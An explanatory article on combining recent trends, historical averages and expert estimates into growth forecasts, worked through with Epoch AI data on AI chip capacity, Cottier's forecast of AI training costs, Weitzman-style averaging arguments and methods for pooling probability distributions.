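# How to combine a fast recent trend, a historical average and expert estimates into one growth forecast

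## Why do a recent trend, a historical average and an expert estimate disagree?

A growth forecast states how fast a quantity, such as sales of a new medicine or a country's electricity use, will rise over a coming period. Forecasters usually start from three kinds of number. A recent trend is the growth rate fitted to the latest data. A historical average is the rate over a much longer period, or across many comparable cases. An expert estimate is a rate given by someone who seems to know more, whether or not the forecaster can check the reasoning. In fast-growing fields, these three rates can differ so widely that the choice between them matters more than anything else in the forecast.

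The market for AI chips is an example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimates how much computing power chip makers sell each quarter. It measures this in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would supply the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, the capacity sold each quarter grew by roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI gave a third figure, 3.3× a year since 2022, which it described as the growth of total computing capacity.

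Part of the gap comes from the period over which growth is measured. The quarterly table behind the January figure adds up to about 90,000 H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2022 and about 530,000 a year later. Most of that increase came from the H100 and its close relative the H200, whose sales rose from 32,000 to 422,000. Any period that includes 2023 therefore includes the launch of that product line. In the same table, sales grew about 2.9× from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

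The rest of the difference comes from whether Epoch counts quarterly sales or the stock, meaning all chips sold so far. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at that rate too, but when sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes longer to slow. Suppose sales have long grown 6× a year and then growth drops to 2.5×. The stock still grows about 3.1× in the first slower year and 2.7× in the second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while new capacity grew 2.7×. The headline for the January figure of 3.3× describes total capacity, but the calculation uses quarterly sales.

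Other choices of what to count change the growth rate further. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, against 2.6× for raw computing capacity. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5× a year. "The trend in AI computing" could therefore mean any of half a dozen numbers, and a forecaster has to specify which one before combining it with other estimates.

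### Units

Three units for growth are in common use, and people slip between them without warning. The growth factor is what the quantity multiplies by in a year, so 2.5× means an increase of 150%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. The third unit is orders of magnitude per year, or OOM per year: the number of factors of ten by which the quantity grows. If *g* is the yearly growth factor, then

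OOM per year = log₁₀ *g*, and doubling time in months = 3.61 ÷ (OOM per year).

| Growth factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7,800× |
| 3.3× | 0.52 | 7 months | 390× |
| 3.1× | 0.49 | 7.4 months | 280× |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 98× |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 32× |
| 1.6× | 0.20 | 18 months | 10× |
| 1.5× | 0.18 | 20 months | 8× |
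| 1.4× | 0.15 | 24 months | 5.6× |

The last column shows why seemingly small disagreements matter. Forecasts of 2.5× and 3.3× growth per year differ by a factor of four after five years.

Measuring growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year is practical because growth rates that multiply become numbers that add. The computing power an industry buys is its spending times the computing power each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 0.17 OOM per year since 2023. Subtracting that from the 0.40 for capacity sold leaves about 0.23 for spending, which is growth of roughly 70% a year. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at about that rate. The figures do not cover exactly the same periods, but working in OOMs makes this rough check quick.

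### Fitting a trend

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of the field, describe trend extrapolation as two steps: find the curve that best fits the past data, then extend it into the future. For something that grows by a roughly constant factor each year, the usual curve is an exponential, which becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. The forecaster therefore takes the logarithm of each data point and fits

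log₁₀ *y* = *a* + *b t*

where *y* is the quantity, *t* is time in years, *a* is the starting level and *b* is the slope. The slope is the growth rate in OOM per year. Epoch's 3.3× comes from exactly this kind of log-linear fit.

The slope is only an estimate, because the points scatter around the line. If they scatter with standard deviation *s*, and *n* of them lie evenly across a window of *T* years, the standard error of the slope is approximately

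3.5 *s* ÷ (*T* √*n*).

Shortening the window makes the estimated trend less precise because it reduces the time span *T* and usually the number of data points *n*. If data arrive at a steady pace, halving the window nearly triples the error in the slope. Moving one point near the end of a short line tilts it more than the same move would tilt a long line.

A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI of the computing power used to train notable AI models shows the size of the effect. Over 2010 to May 2024 the growth rate was 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. Over the last stretch alone, from February 2022, it was 4.4×, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. The two central numbers nearly agree, but the short window could not distinguish a crawl from an explosion. (Those figures are history now. The dashboard's current rate for frontier language models is the 5× given above.)

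Short samples have misled people in this field before. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found from about 15 data points that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11× a year. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used around ten times as many data points and found a doubling time closer to six months, or 4× a year.

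Forecasters still have to make judgment calls when they have more data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that growth among the ten largest models of the day had slowed around 2018. Growth after the slowdown was 4.2× a year if two unusual game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were excluded, and 3.3× if they were included. Either choice is defensible, and the standard error formula can't be used to decide between them.

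The formula also assumes that the scatter is independent from one point to the next. This is doubtful for chips because they arrive in generations, so a single cause can push several quarters in a row below the trend line. Epoch AI notes some sign that growth in capacity sold has slowed further within the period since 2024, but this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, whose first sales had not yet appeared in the company's accounts for the quarter ending in July. Treating such quarters as separate pieces of evidence makes the slope seem more certain than it is.

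### What each estimate contains

A recent trend reflects present conditions, such as current prices, investors and products. A great strength of using the trend is that forecasters can account for these conditions without having to understand them. But it contains no information about how long the conditions will last.

Some recent trends are too fast to last. Sales of computing capacity grew at a rate of 6× a year in 2023, but that rate would have been a terrible forecast for the decade. If it continued and chips kept improving at their present pace, spending would have to quadruple every year. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Three years of quadrupling would raise it to about $65 trillion, more than half of what the world now produces.

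The historical average is useful because it includes quiet years as well as booms, so it reflects how often fast growth stops. Extreme readings also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression towards the mean. But a long average mixes periods that may have little in common. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* reports that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010. A forecaster who used that rate in 2010 would have expected about 150-fold growth by 2022, whereas doubling every six months, the rate the paper found for the deep-learning period, gives about 17 million-fold.

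Experts may know about causes and plans that past values don't show. For example, Epoch AI fitted a line to the ten record-holders for largest single AI data centre between August 2024 and May 2026 and again got growth of 3.3× a year. When it simulated the errors in its own estimates, the rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1×. Extended to July 2027, the central line reaches nearly 3 million H100-equivalents. But data centres take about two years to build, so the contenders for 2027 already appear in satellite images and permit filings. Using this evidence, which the fitted line leaves out, Epoch concluded that no site would be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. At the time, it expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It expected growth to return to the trend around the end of 2027.

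Plans are not always carried out, and experts disagree. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defend a forecast by their firm, SemiAnalysis, that the world will add 43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner had called this too aggressive and guessed about 25, which he described as a hunch. *Datacenters 2027* reports that 40 campuses due that year are at an advanced stage of construction and together add up to more than 24 gigawatts. That is much better evidence than a hunch, at least against a number as low as 25. For the remaining 19 gigawatts or so, most readers have to trust a site-by-site model that the firm sells to subscribers.

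### Where the labels overlap

These three categories can overlap, partly because "recent" has no fixed length. A 2023 forecast of AI training costs used a trend fitted to about thirteen years of data, which would count as a historical average in many industries. The 4.1× rate for training compute is a fourteen-year average, but Epoch AI drew on it in 2024 to describe recent growth.

Expert estimates overlap with the recent trend and the historical average, because experts look at the same data. In May 2026 Epoch AI suggested that global computing capacity would grow that year at about the 2025 rate of 3×. It reasoned that the big cloud companies were raising capital spending by some 70% a year and planned to continue, and that chips historically deliver about 30% more for the money each year. The companies' plans are new information, but the spending growth is itself a recent trend and the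 chip improvement a historical average, though of other quantities. If this estimate agrees with the fitted trend in chip sales, the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since both rest partly on the same boom in spending.

Tsai and colleagues note that no technology-forecasting method is generally accepted as superior. They discuss both extrapolation and expert methods such as Delphi, in which a panel answers questionnaires to try to reach an informed consensus. Which method to use depends on the available data and experts, the field, and what the users need.

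### Stating the uncertainty

A single growth rate doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A probability distribution does, by spreading a total probability of one over all the values the quantity might take. The median is the value with half the probability on either side. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, leaving a 5% chance of a lower value and a 5% chance of a higher one. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match what happens, and it can't be judged from one forecast. If a forecaster gives a hundred 90% intervals and about ninety contain the true value, the forecaster is well calibrated. If only sixty do, the intervals were too narrow.

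A forecaster who copies the confidence interval from a trend fit into a forecast will usually be overconfident. Epoch AI's January estimate of 3.3× a year had a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, and the rate since 2024, 2.5×, is below that whole range. This doesn't make the interval wrong, because it described only how precisely the data since 2022 fixed the slope of a straight line, assuming a straight line was the right shape. It didn't allow for a bend in the line, which may well be the larger risk when forecasting the next five years.

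Sometimes even a wider interval is hard to justify because people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. This is called deep uncertainty. For example, the leading AI companies' own computing power has recently grown about 4× a year, faster than the industry's total. Epoch AI argues that once those companies use most of the world's supply, keeping up 4× would require total AI capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Forecasters cannot work out the chance of this from chip-sales data, so one may put it at 5% and another at 50%. The growth rate they should expect in the 2030s depends heavily on that probability.

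## How did one forecast of AI training costs combine all three?

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023), Ben Cottier sought one growth rate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run. His data gave a fast trend and a slow one, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose forecasts he took seriously, expected slower growth than either. The forecast's numbers are now out of date, but its method is still useful to study because Cottier published each step, including the ones he took by intuition.

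### The data

Cottier estimated costs for 124 notable machine learning systems from 2009 to 2022. He counted only the computing hardware for the final training run, leaving out staff, electricity and failed attempts. Developers rarely publish even that, so he worked it out as

cost = training compute ÷ compute per dollar

where training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. For compute per dollar he used the long-run trend in graphics chips, which doubles about every 2.5 years. He assumed that developers get 35% of a chip's peak speed and replace it after two years.

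Those last two assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two. But if the error is the same for every system, it moves the whole line up or down without changing the slope. Cottier therefore trusted his growth rates more than his dollar figures.

The slope came out at 0.51 OOM per year. Subtracting the growth in compute per dollar (0.12 OOM per year) from the growth in training compute (about 0.65) gives nearly the same answer, 0.53. Cottier also tried the prices of the Nvidia chips that developers had used, which he could find for 48 systems, and got 0.44. The smaller sample explains the difference, because his first method also gives 0.44 on those 48 systems. Combining the two results gave 0.49, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. At that rate, costs triple every year.

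He then fitted a separate line to 25 unusually large systems from late 2015 onwards. Their cost had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude per year (interval 0.1 to 0.4), or about 1.6× per year.

The slow line covers only the last seven years, so in this case the more recent data gave the lower rate. The long-run average came from the expert, Cotra. Cottier understood her to expect that spending growth would return after 2025 to an older, slower rate, close to the rate at which hardware improves.

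### Why the largest systems seemed to grow more slowly

The "large-scale" category comes from *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. The researchers first picked out by eye the systems that seemed to belong to a separate, more expensive trend, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Cottier used their list and added five newer systems, also chosen by eye.

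Starting the list with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, flattens the line. Cottier estimates that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, cost $1.5 million in 2017, about 5,000 times what the trend for all systems gives for that date. No system beat that record for roughly four years. Google's language model PaLM did so in 2022, at $3.2 million, but that was only about 50 times the trend. Because the points start far above the trend and end much closer to it, a line through them has to rise more slowly than the trend does.

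Cottier thought this was the main reason for the gap, but still concluded that spending on the largest systems had slowed. The evidence for a slowdown was rather weak. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* had already noted that the apparent slowdown in large systems might be noise, and found that compute for record-setting models grew equally fast before and after September 2015. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, later defined frontier models as those among the ten most compute-intensive when released. They found that costs had grown by 0.38 OOM per year since 2016, nearly twice the earlier figure.

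The two lines also could not both continue. They implied that in 2022 an average system cost about $80,000 and a large one about $1 million. At their respective growth rates, the average system would cost as much as the large one in roughly four years, and by 2030 it would cost $500 million while a "large" one cost $80 million. Cottier noted that either the cost of large systems would have to grow faster or the cost of ordinary ones more slowly. Which of these happens matters a great deal for a forecast reaching into the 2030s.

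The trend for all systems also depends on the dates chosen, though less strongly. It is 0.44 OOM per year if the data start in September 2015, and 0.58 if they start in October 2017, after the AlphaGo systems.

### From 0.49 to 0.2 in four steps

Cottier asked which constant growth rate would best predict the cost of the training run that produces transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Cotra, he assumed that spending would grow steadily until the size of the economy limited it.

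He first mixed the two trends, treating each as a probability distribution over growth rates. The mixture had a mean of 0.39 OOM per year, or about 2.5×, and a 90% interval of 0.13 to 0.55. That mean implies a weight of about 60% on the trend for all systems. It is a slightly odd starting point because it lies near the bottom of one trend's interval and near the top of the other's.

Next he checked whether 0.39 was plausible. He borrowed a spending ceiling from Cotra, 1% of the GDP of the richest country, and put it at $200 billion for the United States. The most expensive system in his data was Minerva, a Google language model that cost about $3 million. In powers of ten these are 11.3 and 6.5, so spending reaches the ceiling in

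2023 + (11.3 − 6.5) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2035.

For comparison, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $258 billion in 2021. Cottier thought a $200 billion training run by 2035 was more than 10% likely, but not more than 50%. His best guess for the growth rate therefore had to be below 0.4.

In the third step, Cottier cut the figure by 25%, from 0.39 to 0.29, and rounded it to 0.3, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4. Besides the ceiling, two arguments had persuaded him. Cotra argued that spending would double only every two years after 2025, and Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that if the recent trend continued, a single training run would soon cost more than US GDP. Cottier called the result his independent impression, meaning what a forecaster believes based on evidence and arguments, before giving weight to other people's opinions.

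Finally, he deferred more strongly to Cotra by going back to 0.39 and cutting it by 50% instead of 25%, which gave 0.2 with an interval of 0.1 to 0.3. This was his all-things-considered view, which also takes into account what other people believe.

The ceiling check restates a growth estimate as a dollar amount, without adding any data. Given the starting cost, someone who thinks a $200 billion run by 2035 is less than 50% likely is implicitly putting median growth below 0.39 OOM per year. Restating the estimate in dollars helps because hardly anyone has intuitions about OOM per year, while many people have some about what a company would spend on one project.

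Cottier also ran the check from a starting cost that he did not keep. In his final forecasts he expected the most expensive run to cost $200 million or more by the start of 2025. Growth of 0.39 from there reaches $200 billion before 2033. To put the crossing no earlier than 2035, the rate would have to be at most

(11.3 − 8.3) ÷ 10 = 0.30,

which is the figure he reached with the 25% cut. So his independent impression had somewhat better support than he gave it, provided one shares his sense of what companies would spend by 2035.

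### What the rates imply for dates

Cottier used each growth rate to calculate the year when the most expensive training run would cost more than $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021.

| Forecast | Starting cost | OOM per year | Year of crossing | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Trend for large systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
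| Independent impression | $200 million, 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| All-things-considered view | $380 million, 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

The starting costs in the last two rows differ because Cottier deferred to other people's estimates there as well. He estimated that PaLM cost $3.2 million, while others estimated $9 million to $23 million. Their estimates used cloud customers' prices, which are higher than what Google pays for its own machines, but he still suspected that his figures were too low and roughly doubled them.

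He deferred to others on both the growth rate and the starting cost, and the two changes shift the forecast in opposite directions. By the simple formula, his independent impression crosses the threshold in 2035. (The simulation behind the published years gives dates about a year later.) Lowering the growth rate to 0.2 moves the crossing to 2040, and raising the starting cost brings it back to 2039. The years alone therefore make his deference on growth look smaller than it was.

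The intervals for the last two forecasts are rough. When Cottier used the full distribution of growth rates in his simulation, he got implausible results, such as waits of a hundred years, presumably because some simulated rates were close to zero and the formula divides by the rate. He used the two ends of the growth interval instead, and warned that the resulting ranges might be too wide.

### The weights behind the cuts

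A cut of 25% or 50% doesn't say how much the forecaster trusts the expert. That takes a little algebra. Suppose the new rate is a weighted average of Cottier's 0.39 and Cotra's rate, with weight *w* on Cotra. According to Epoch AI, which summarised her report in 2022, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, which is 0.15 OOM per year. Then

(1 − *w*) × 0.39 + *w* × 0.15 = new rate,

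and therefore

*w* = (0.39 − new rate) ÷ 0.24.

The 25% cut gives a new rate of 0.2925, so *w* is 0.0975 ÷ 0.24, or 41%. The 50% cut gives 0.195, so *w* is 0.195 ÷ 0.24, or 81%.

Cotra's number is in some doubt. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, but 2 years from 2025 to 2040, and Cottier noticed that Cotra's spreadsheet also had 2.5. That slower rate, 0.12 OOM per year, lowers the implied weights a little.

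| New rate | Cut from 0.39 | Weight on Cotra if her rate is 0.15 | Weight on Cotra if her rate is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 25% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.27 | 31% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.195 | 50% | 81% | 72% |
| 0.15 | 62% | 100% | 89% |

Adjusting the growth rate "down by 50%" put 80% of the weight on Cotra's estimate, which the forecaster probably didn't intend. The phrase suggests meeting her halfway, but that would have given 0.27, a cut of only 31%. A percentage cut moves the forecaster's number toward zero rather than toward the expert's estimate. If Cotra's rate had been 0.25, a 50% cut would have gone below it.

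Cottier may really have wanted to side mostly with Cotra, and his final forecast fits that reading. Hadshar reports that Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. If the cost then grew by 0.15 OOM per year, it would reach $233 billion in about 2041. Cottier's all-things-considered numbers, which he reached after analyzing 124 systems, give 2039 by the same formula, a difference of only two years.

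The ceiling check and Lohn and Musser's argument also went into the first cut, so the 41% is best read as the weight on Cotra that alone would have had the same effect. The weights are also imprecise because the published rates are rounded. A rate published as 0.2 could be anything from 0.15, which implies a weight of 100%, to 0.25, which implies 58%.

Cotra's arguments had already moved the forecast towards her estimate. Deference to her then moved it further, from 0.29 to 0.195, closing 68% of the remaining gap.

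### Does the reasoning hold up?

Cottier acknowledged that both cuts were intuitive and that he had no principled calculation for the size of the second. Weighting an expert's estimate always takes some judgment, but a percentage cut is also hard to update. If Cotra had revised her rate from 0.15 to 0.12, a forecaster who had given it a weight of 81% would have lowered the forecast from 0.195 to 0.17, whereas one who had written "down by 50%" would have had no rule for revising it.

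The cuts also made the forecast look more certain. Cottier scaled the whole interval along with the central estimate, so a range of 0.13 to 0.55 shrank to 0.1 to 0.3 after rounding. Disagreement from a well-informed person is a poor reason to halve the width of an interval. About 60% of his original mixture came from a trend whose interval starts at 0.37, so if he had kept a 19% chance that the mixture was right, the chance of growth above 0.3 would have been at least 11%, compared with about 5% under his published interval.

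Cottier used Cotra's ceiling to set up the plausibility check, her argument about slower growth to help justify the first cut, and her opinion to justify the second. Deferring to someone after already using her argument can be legitimate, because she may know things she didn't write down, or he may have underrated what she did write. But deferring needs a reason of that sort, and Cottier gave none when he made the second cut, so he may have counted the same argument twice.

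Cottier also adopted Cotra's growth rate without asking whether her starting date for the slowdown still fitted his cost estimates. Cotra expected growth to slow because raising money becomes harder once a training run costs more than about $1 billion, and she thought runs would reach that level by 2025. Extending the trend in Cottier's uncorrected costs gave only about $60 million for that date. At 0.5 OOM per year, reaching $1 billion would take almost two and a half more years, so her reason for a slowdown would apply from about mid-2027. His corrected figure of $380 million shortens the delay to less than a year.

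Lohn and Musser's argument also repeats the ceiling check, because it extends the trend until spending becomes absurd and concludes that growth must slow. They applied it to costs growing by about 1 OOM per year, more than twice Cottier's 0.39. At 0.39 OOMs per year from Minerva's cost, spending wouldn't reach the whole of US GDP until about 2040. Cottier reasonably treated the implausibility of such spending as mostly independent of his disagreements with them over the data. But he had just made the same kind of check with a ceiling a hundred times lower, so their argument should have moved his forecast very little further.

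The last problem is that the headline gives only Cottier's forecast of 0.2, which is a single constant rate for the whole period until transformative AI. He also wrote, consistently with that forecast, that growth over shorter spans of two to five years would most likely exceed 0.3 at some point, because investment would pick up once AI was plainly having a large effect on the economy.

Suppose costs grow by 0.5 OOM per year for four years and then by 0.1 OOM per year for twelve. The average over the sixteen years is 0.2 OOM per year, so a forecaster who used that constant rate would correctly predict the final cost. But costs would rise 100-fold in the first four years, and the forecaster would have predicted only about a sixfold rise.

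## What should be averaged: growth rates, doubling times, final levels or whole distributions?

A forecaster can write each growth estimate as a rate, a doubling time, a yearly growth factor or a final level. Even if all three estimates get equal weight, the forecast depends on which of these forms the forecaster averages.

We can try this on three estimates of growth in the cost of a training run, taken from Cottier's forecast for Epoch AI: 0.49 orders of magnitude per year from the trend for all systems, 0.20 from the trend for large systems, and 0.15 from Cotra. Over ten years, these rates multiply the cost by about 79,000, 100 and 32.

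| Quantity averaged | Average | Growth over two years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 16.5 months | 2.7× | 154× |
| Rates | 0.28 OOM per year | 3.6× | 631× |
| Yearly growth factors | 2.03× | 4.1× | 1,180× |
| Final levels | (depends on the horizon) | 4.7× | 26,500× |
| None: take the median estimate | 0.20 OOM per year | 2.5× | 100× |

The highest answer is less than twice the lowest after two years, but 265 times the lowest after ten. With the same three estimates and weights, a forecast starting from the $3.27 million that Cottier estimated for Minerva could be $330 million or $87 billion a decade later.

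Averaging final levels gives a higher forecast than averaging growth rates, and averaging doubling times gives a lower one. The reason is Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average point. The level after *T* years, 10^(*gT*), and the doubling time, 0.30 ÷ *g*, both bend upwards when plotted against the growth rate *g*. The average level is therefore higher than the level at the average rate, and the average doubling time is longer than the doubling time at the average rate, which means slower growth.

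How much this matters depends on how sharply the curve bends over the range of the estimates. While the effect is small, averaging levels instead of rates raises the forecast by roughly

1.15 × *s*² × *T*² orders of magnitude,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the estimated rates, here 0.15. That is 0.10 for two years, or about 27%. Because the horizon enters as a square, a choice that is harmless in a two-year forecast can dominate a ten-year one.

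### Which average suits which purpose

Each average is right for some question. Suppose a government will collect a 1% tax on the cost of the largest training run ten years from now and wants to know the expected revenue. Revenue is proportional to the final level, so the government should average final levels. That average also minimises the expected squared error in dollars.

A forecaster who thinks that ten times too high is as bad as ten times too low should average the growth rates, which minimises the expected squared error in orders of magnitude. Averaging the doubling times instead gives the average wait to reach a given level. At the three rates, hundredfold growth takes 4.1, 10 and 13.3 years, an average of 9.1 years, which is also how long it takes at the average doubling time of 16.5 months.

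The median suits a forecaster who wants to be too high as often as too low. It also gives the same forecast whether you take it over growth rates, doubling times, final levels or dates. But it ignores how far away the other estimates are, and with only three estimates it depends entirely on the middle one. For example, Cottier rounded the trend for large systems from about 0.25 to 0.2, and using the unrounded figure would raise the median forecast from 100× to 316×.

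The average final level has the opposite weakness, because the fast trend supplies 99.8% of it. The 26,500× average is almost exactly a third of the fast forecast. If the forecaster gave the fast trend a 10% chance of lasting a decade instead of 33%, the average would fall to about 8,000×, and the other two estimates would still hardly affect it.

### Weitzman's argument and its mirror image

Economists faced the same problem when valuing the distant future. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which money's present value falls the later it is received. At a rate *r*, a dollar received in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) dollars now, a number called the discount factor. Nobody knows what the right rate will be a century from now, so averaging the plausible rates seems natural.

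Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued for averaging discount factors rather than discount rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At the average rate of 4%, a dollar in a hundred years is worth 2 cents today. But it is worth 37 cents at 1% and a tenth of a cent at 7%, so its expected value is 18 cents. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same value.

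In general, if rate *r*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ, the effective rate for a horizon of *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = −(1/*t*) ln Σ *p*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*).

When discount factors are averaged across scenarios, the effective discount rate starts at the ordinary average of the scenarios' rates and falls over time towards the lowest one. Each scenario's weight is its probability multiplied by its discount factor. Discount factors shrink faster at higher rates, so scenarios with high rates gradually lose influence.

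For growth, the sign in the exponent changes and the drift goes the other way. The effective growth rate over *T* years is

*G*(*T*) = (1/*T*) log₁₀ Σ *p*ᵢ 10^(*g*ᵢ*T*).

For the three training-cost estimates, the growth rate implied by the average final level is 0.31 OOM per year over one year, 0.34 over two, 0.40 over five, 0.44 over ten and 0.47 over twenty. It approaches 0.49, the highest of the three estimates, if the forecaster gives the fast trend any nonzero probability, though it takes longer when that probability is smaller.

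The economist Christian Gollier had found this upward drift in discounting too. He carried the cost of an investment forward to the date of its payoff, instead of bringing the payoff back to the present. This requires averaging e^(*rt*), which in the example above gives an effective rate of 6.3% instead of 1.7%. Two methods that both looked reasonable thus led to opposite conclusions about projects such as slowing climate change.

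Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the conflict. Both methods had treated a dollar as equally valuable in every scenario, although an extra dollar is worth more to people when they have less to spend. Once Gollier and Weitzman corrected the probabilities for this, the two methods gave the same rate, which fell towards the minimum.

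This result is about what future money is worth, whereas the upward drift in *G*(*T*) is simple arithmetic about an expected level, so the result is not a reason for a growth forecaster to favour the lowest rate. But a forecaster, too, has to know what the average is for before choosing what to average.

The drift also depends on each rate lasting for the whole period. In Gollier and Weitzman's model, the true rate becomes known at the start and never changes. Weitzman noted that if rates eventually return to normal, his result can hold for centuries but not forever. Training costs would hit a limit much sooner, and over long horizons that limit affects the average far more than the fast growth rate does. Over twenty years, averaging the three final levels gives $6.9 quadrillion for a single training run, more than fifty times the world's annual output. If spending stops growing at Cottier's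 ceiling of $233 billion, the average is about $90 billion.

### Why dividing by an uncertain rate gives absurd dates

To forecast a date instead of a level, Cottier divided the remaining gap in orders of magnitude (OOM) by the growth rate. The gap from Minerva's cost to $233 billion is 4.86 OOM, which takes 24 years to close at 0.20 OOM per year. But suppose the rate is uncertain and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.091, which matches the width of Cottier's interval for large systems. About 3% of simulated rates fall between zero and 0.049, giving waits of more than a century. Another 1.4% are negative, which puts the date in the past.

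Running more simulations doesn't make the average wait settle, because it jumps whenever a simulation draws a growth rate near zero. The wait grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Under a normal distribution, rates that low are rare, but not rare enough to keep the expected wait finite. These near-zero rates explain the waits of a hundred years that Cottier called "nonsensical".

The median wait is still 24 or 25 years, because a few absurd draws barely move a median. The simplest fix is therefore to report percentiles of the date instead of its average. If growth might stop, the forecast should also include a probability that spending never reaches the target. If it can't stop, the forecaster should use a distribution for the growth rate that excludes zero, such as a lognormal.

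Cottier's own fix, which used only the two ends of the growth interval, made the range of dates too wide, as he suspected. His latest date, 2062, assumes both the slowest growth (0.1 OOM per year) and the lowest starting cost ($55 million). The two are less likely to occur together than either is on its own, so the chance of a date beyond 2062 was less than 5%.

### Three ways to pool distributions

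So far each estimate has been a single number. When each comes with uncertainty, the forecaster has to combine whole distributions. Let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability density that estimate *i* gives to a growth rate *x*, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight on estimate *i*, with the weights adding up to one.

The linear pool averages the densities:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*).

The logarithmic pool multiplies them, each raised to the power of its weight, then divides by a constant *C* so that the total probability is one:

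*f*(*x*) = Π *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*w*ᵢ ÷ *C*.

Quantile averaging combines the distributions percentile by percentile. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the growth rate that estimate *i* expects the truth to fall below with probability *p*, then

*Q*(*p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*p*).

The new 5th percentile is the average of the 5th percentiles, the new median is the average of the medians, and so on.

This comparison uses normal distributions centred on 0.49, 0.20 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.058, 0.091 and 0.061. The first two standard deviations are implied by Cottier's 90% intervals. The third, for Cotra's estimate, is an assumption taken from the interval around Cottier's final forecast.

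For the linear pool, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of the three variances plus the variance of the three centres, or 0.0051 + 0.0225 = 0.0276. This gives a standard deviation of 0.17, and most of that spread comes from disagreement between the estimates. Quantile averaging of normal distributions averages their standard deviations, which gives 0.07. The logarithmic pool averages the reciprocals of the variances, which gives a standard deviation of 0.066.

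| Pool | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance of 0.30 to 0.40 | Chance of 0.49 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.55 | 6% | 17% |
| Logarithmic | 0.31 | 0.066 | 0.20 to 0.41 | 46% | 0.3% |
| Quantile average | 0.28 | 0.070 | 0.16 to 0.40 | 34% | 0.1% |

The linear pool has two peaks, one near 0.16, where the two slow estimates merge, and one at 0.49, with a low point between them at about 0.36. The other two pools each have a single peak close to 0.3, where none of the three estimates peaks. They also give almost no probability to growth of 0.49 or more, which has a probability of one half under the fast trend.

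With normal distributions, the spread of these two narrow pools doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. If the fast trend had been 0.9 instead of 0.49, their centres would have moved but their standard deviations would have stayed the same. A forecaster who uses either pool assumes that the disagreement between the estimates is not evidence of how uncertain the answer is.

Which pooling method gives the higher forecast also depends on whether you report the median or the mean. Over ten years, the linear pool has a lower median than quantile averaging (about 180× versus about 630×) but a much higher mean (about 65,000× versus 2,300×).

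### When two humps are right

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for choosing between the linear pool and quantile averaging. The linear pool is more suitable when the sources represent rival theories, one of which may be true, because it keeps their disagreement in the forecast. Quantile averaging is more suitable when the sources are noisy readings of the same quantity, because their errors partly cancel.

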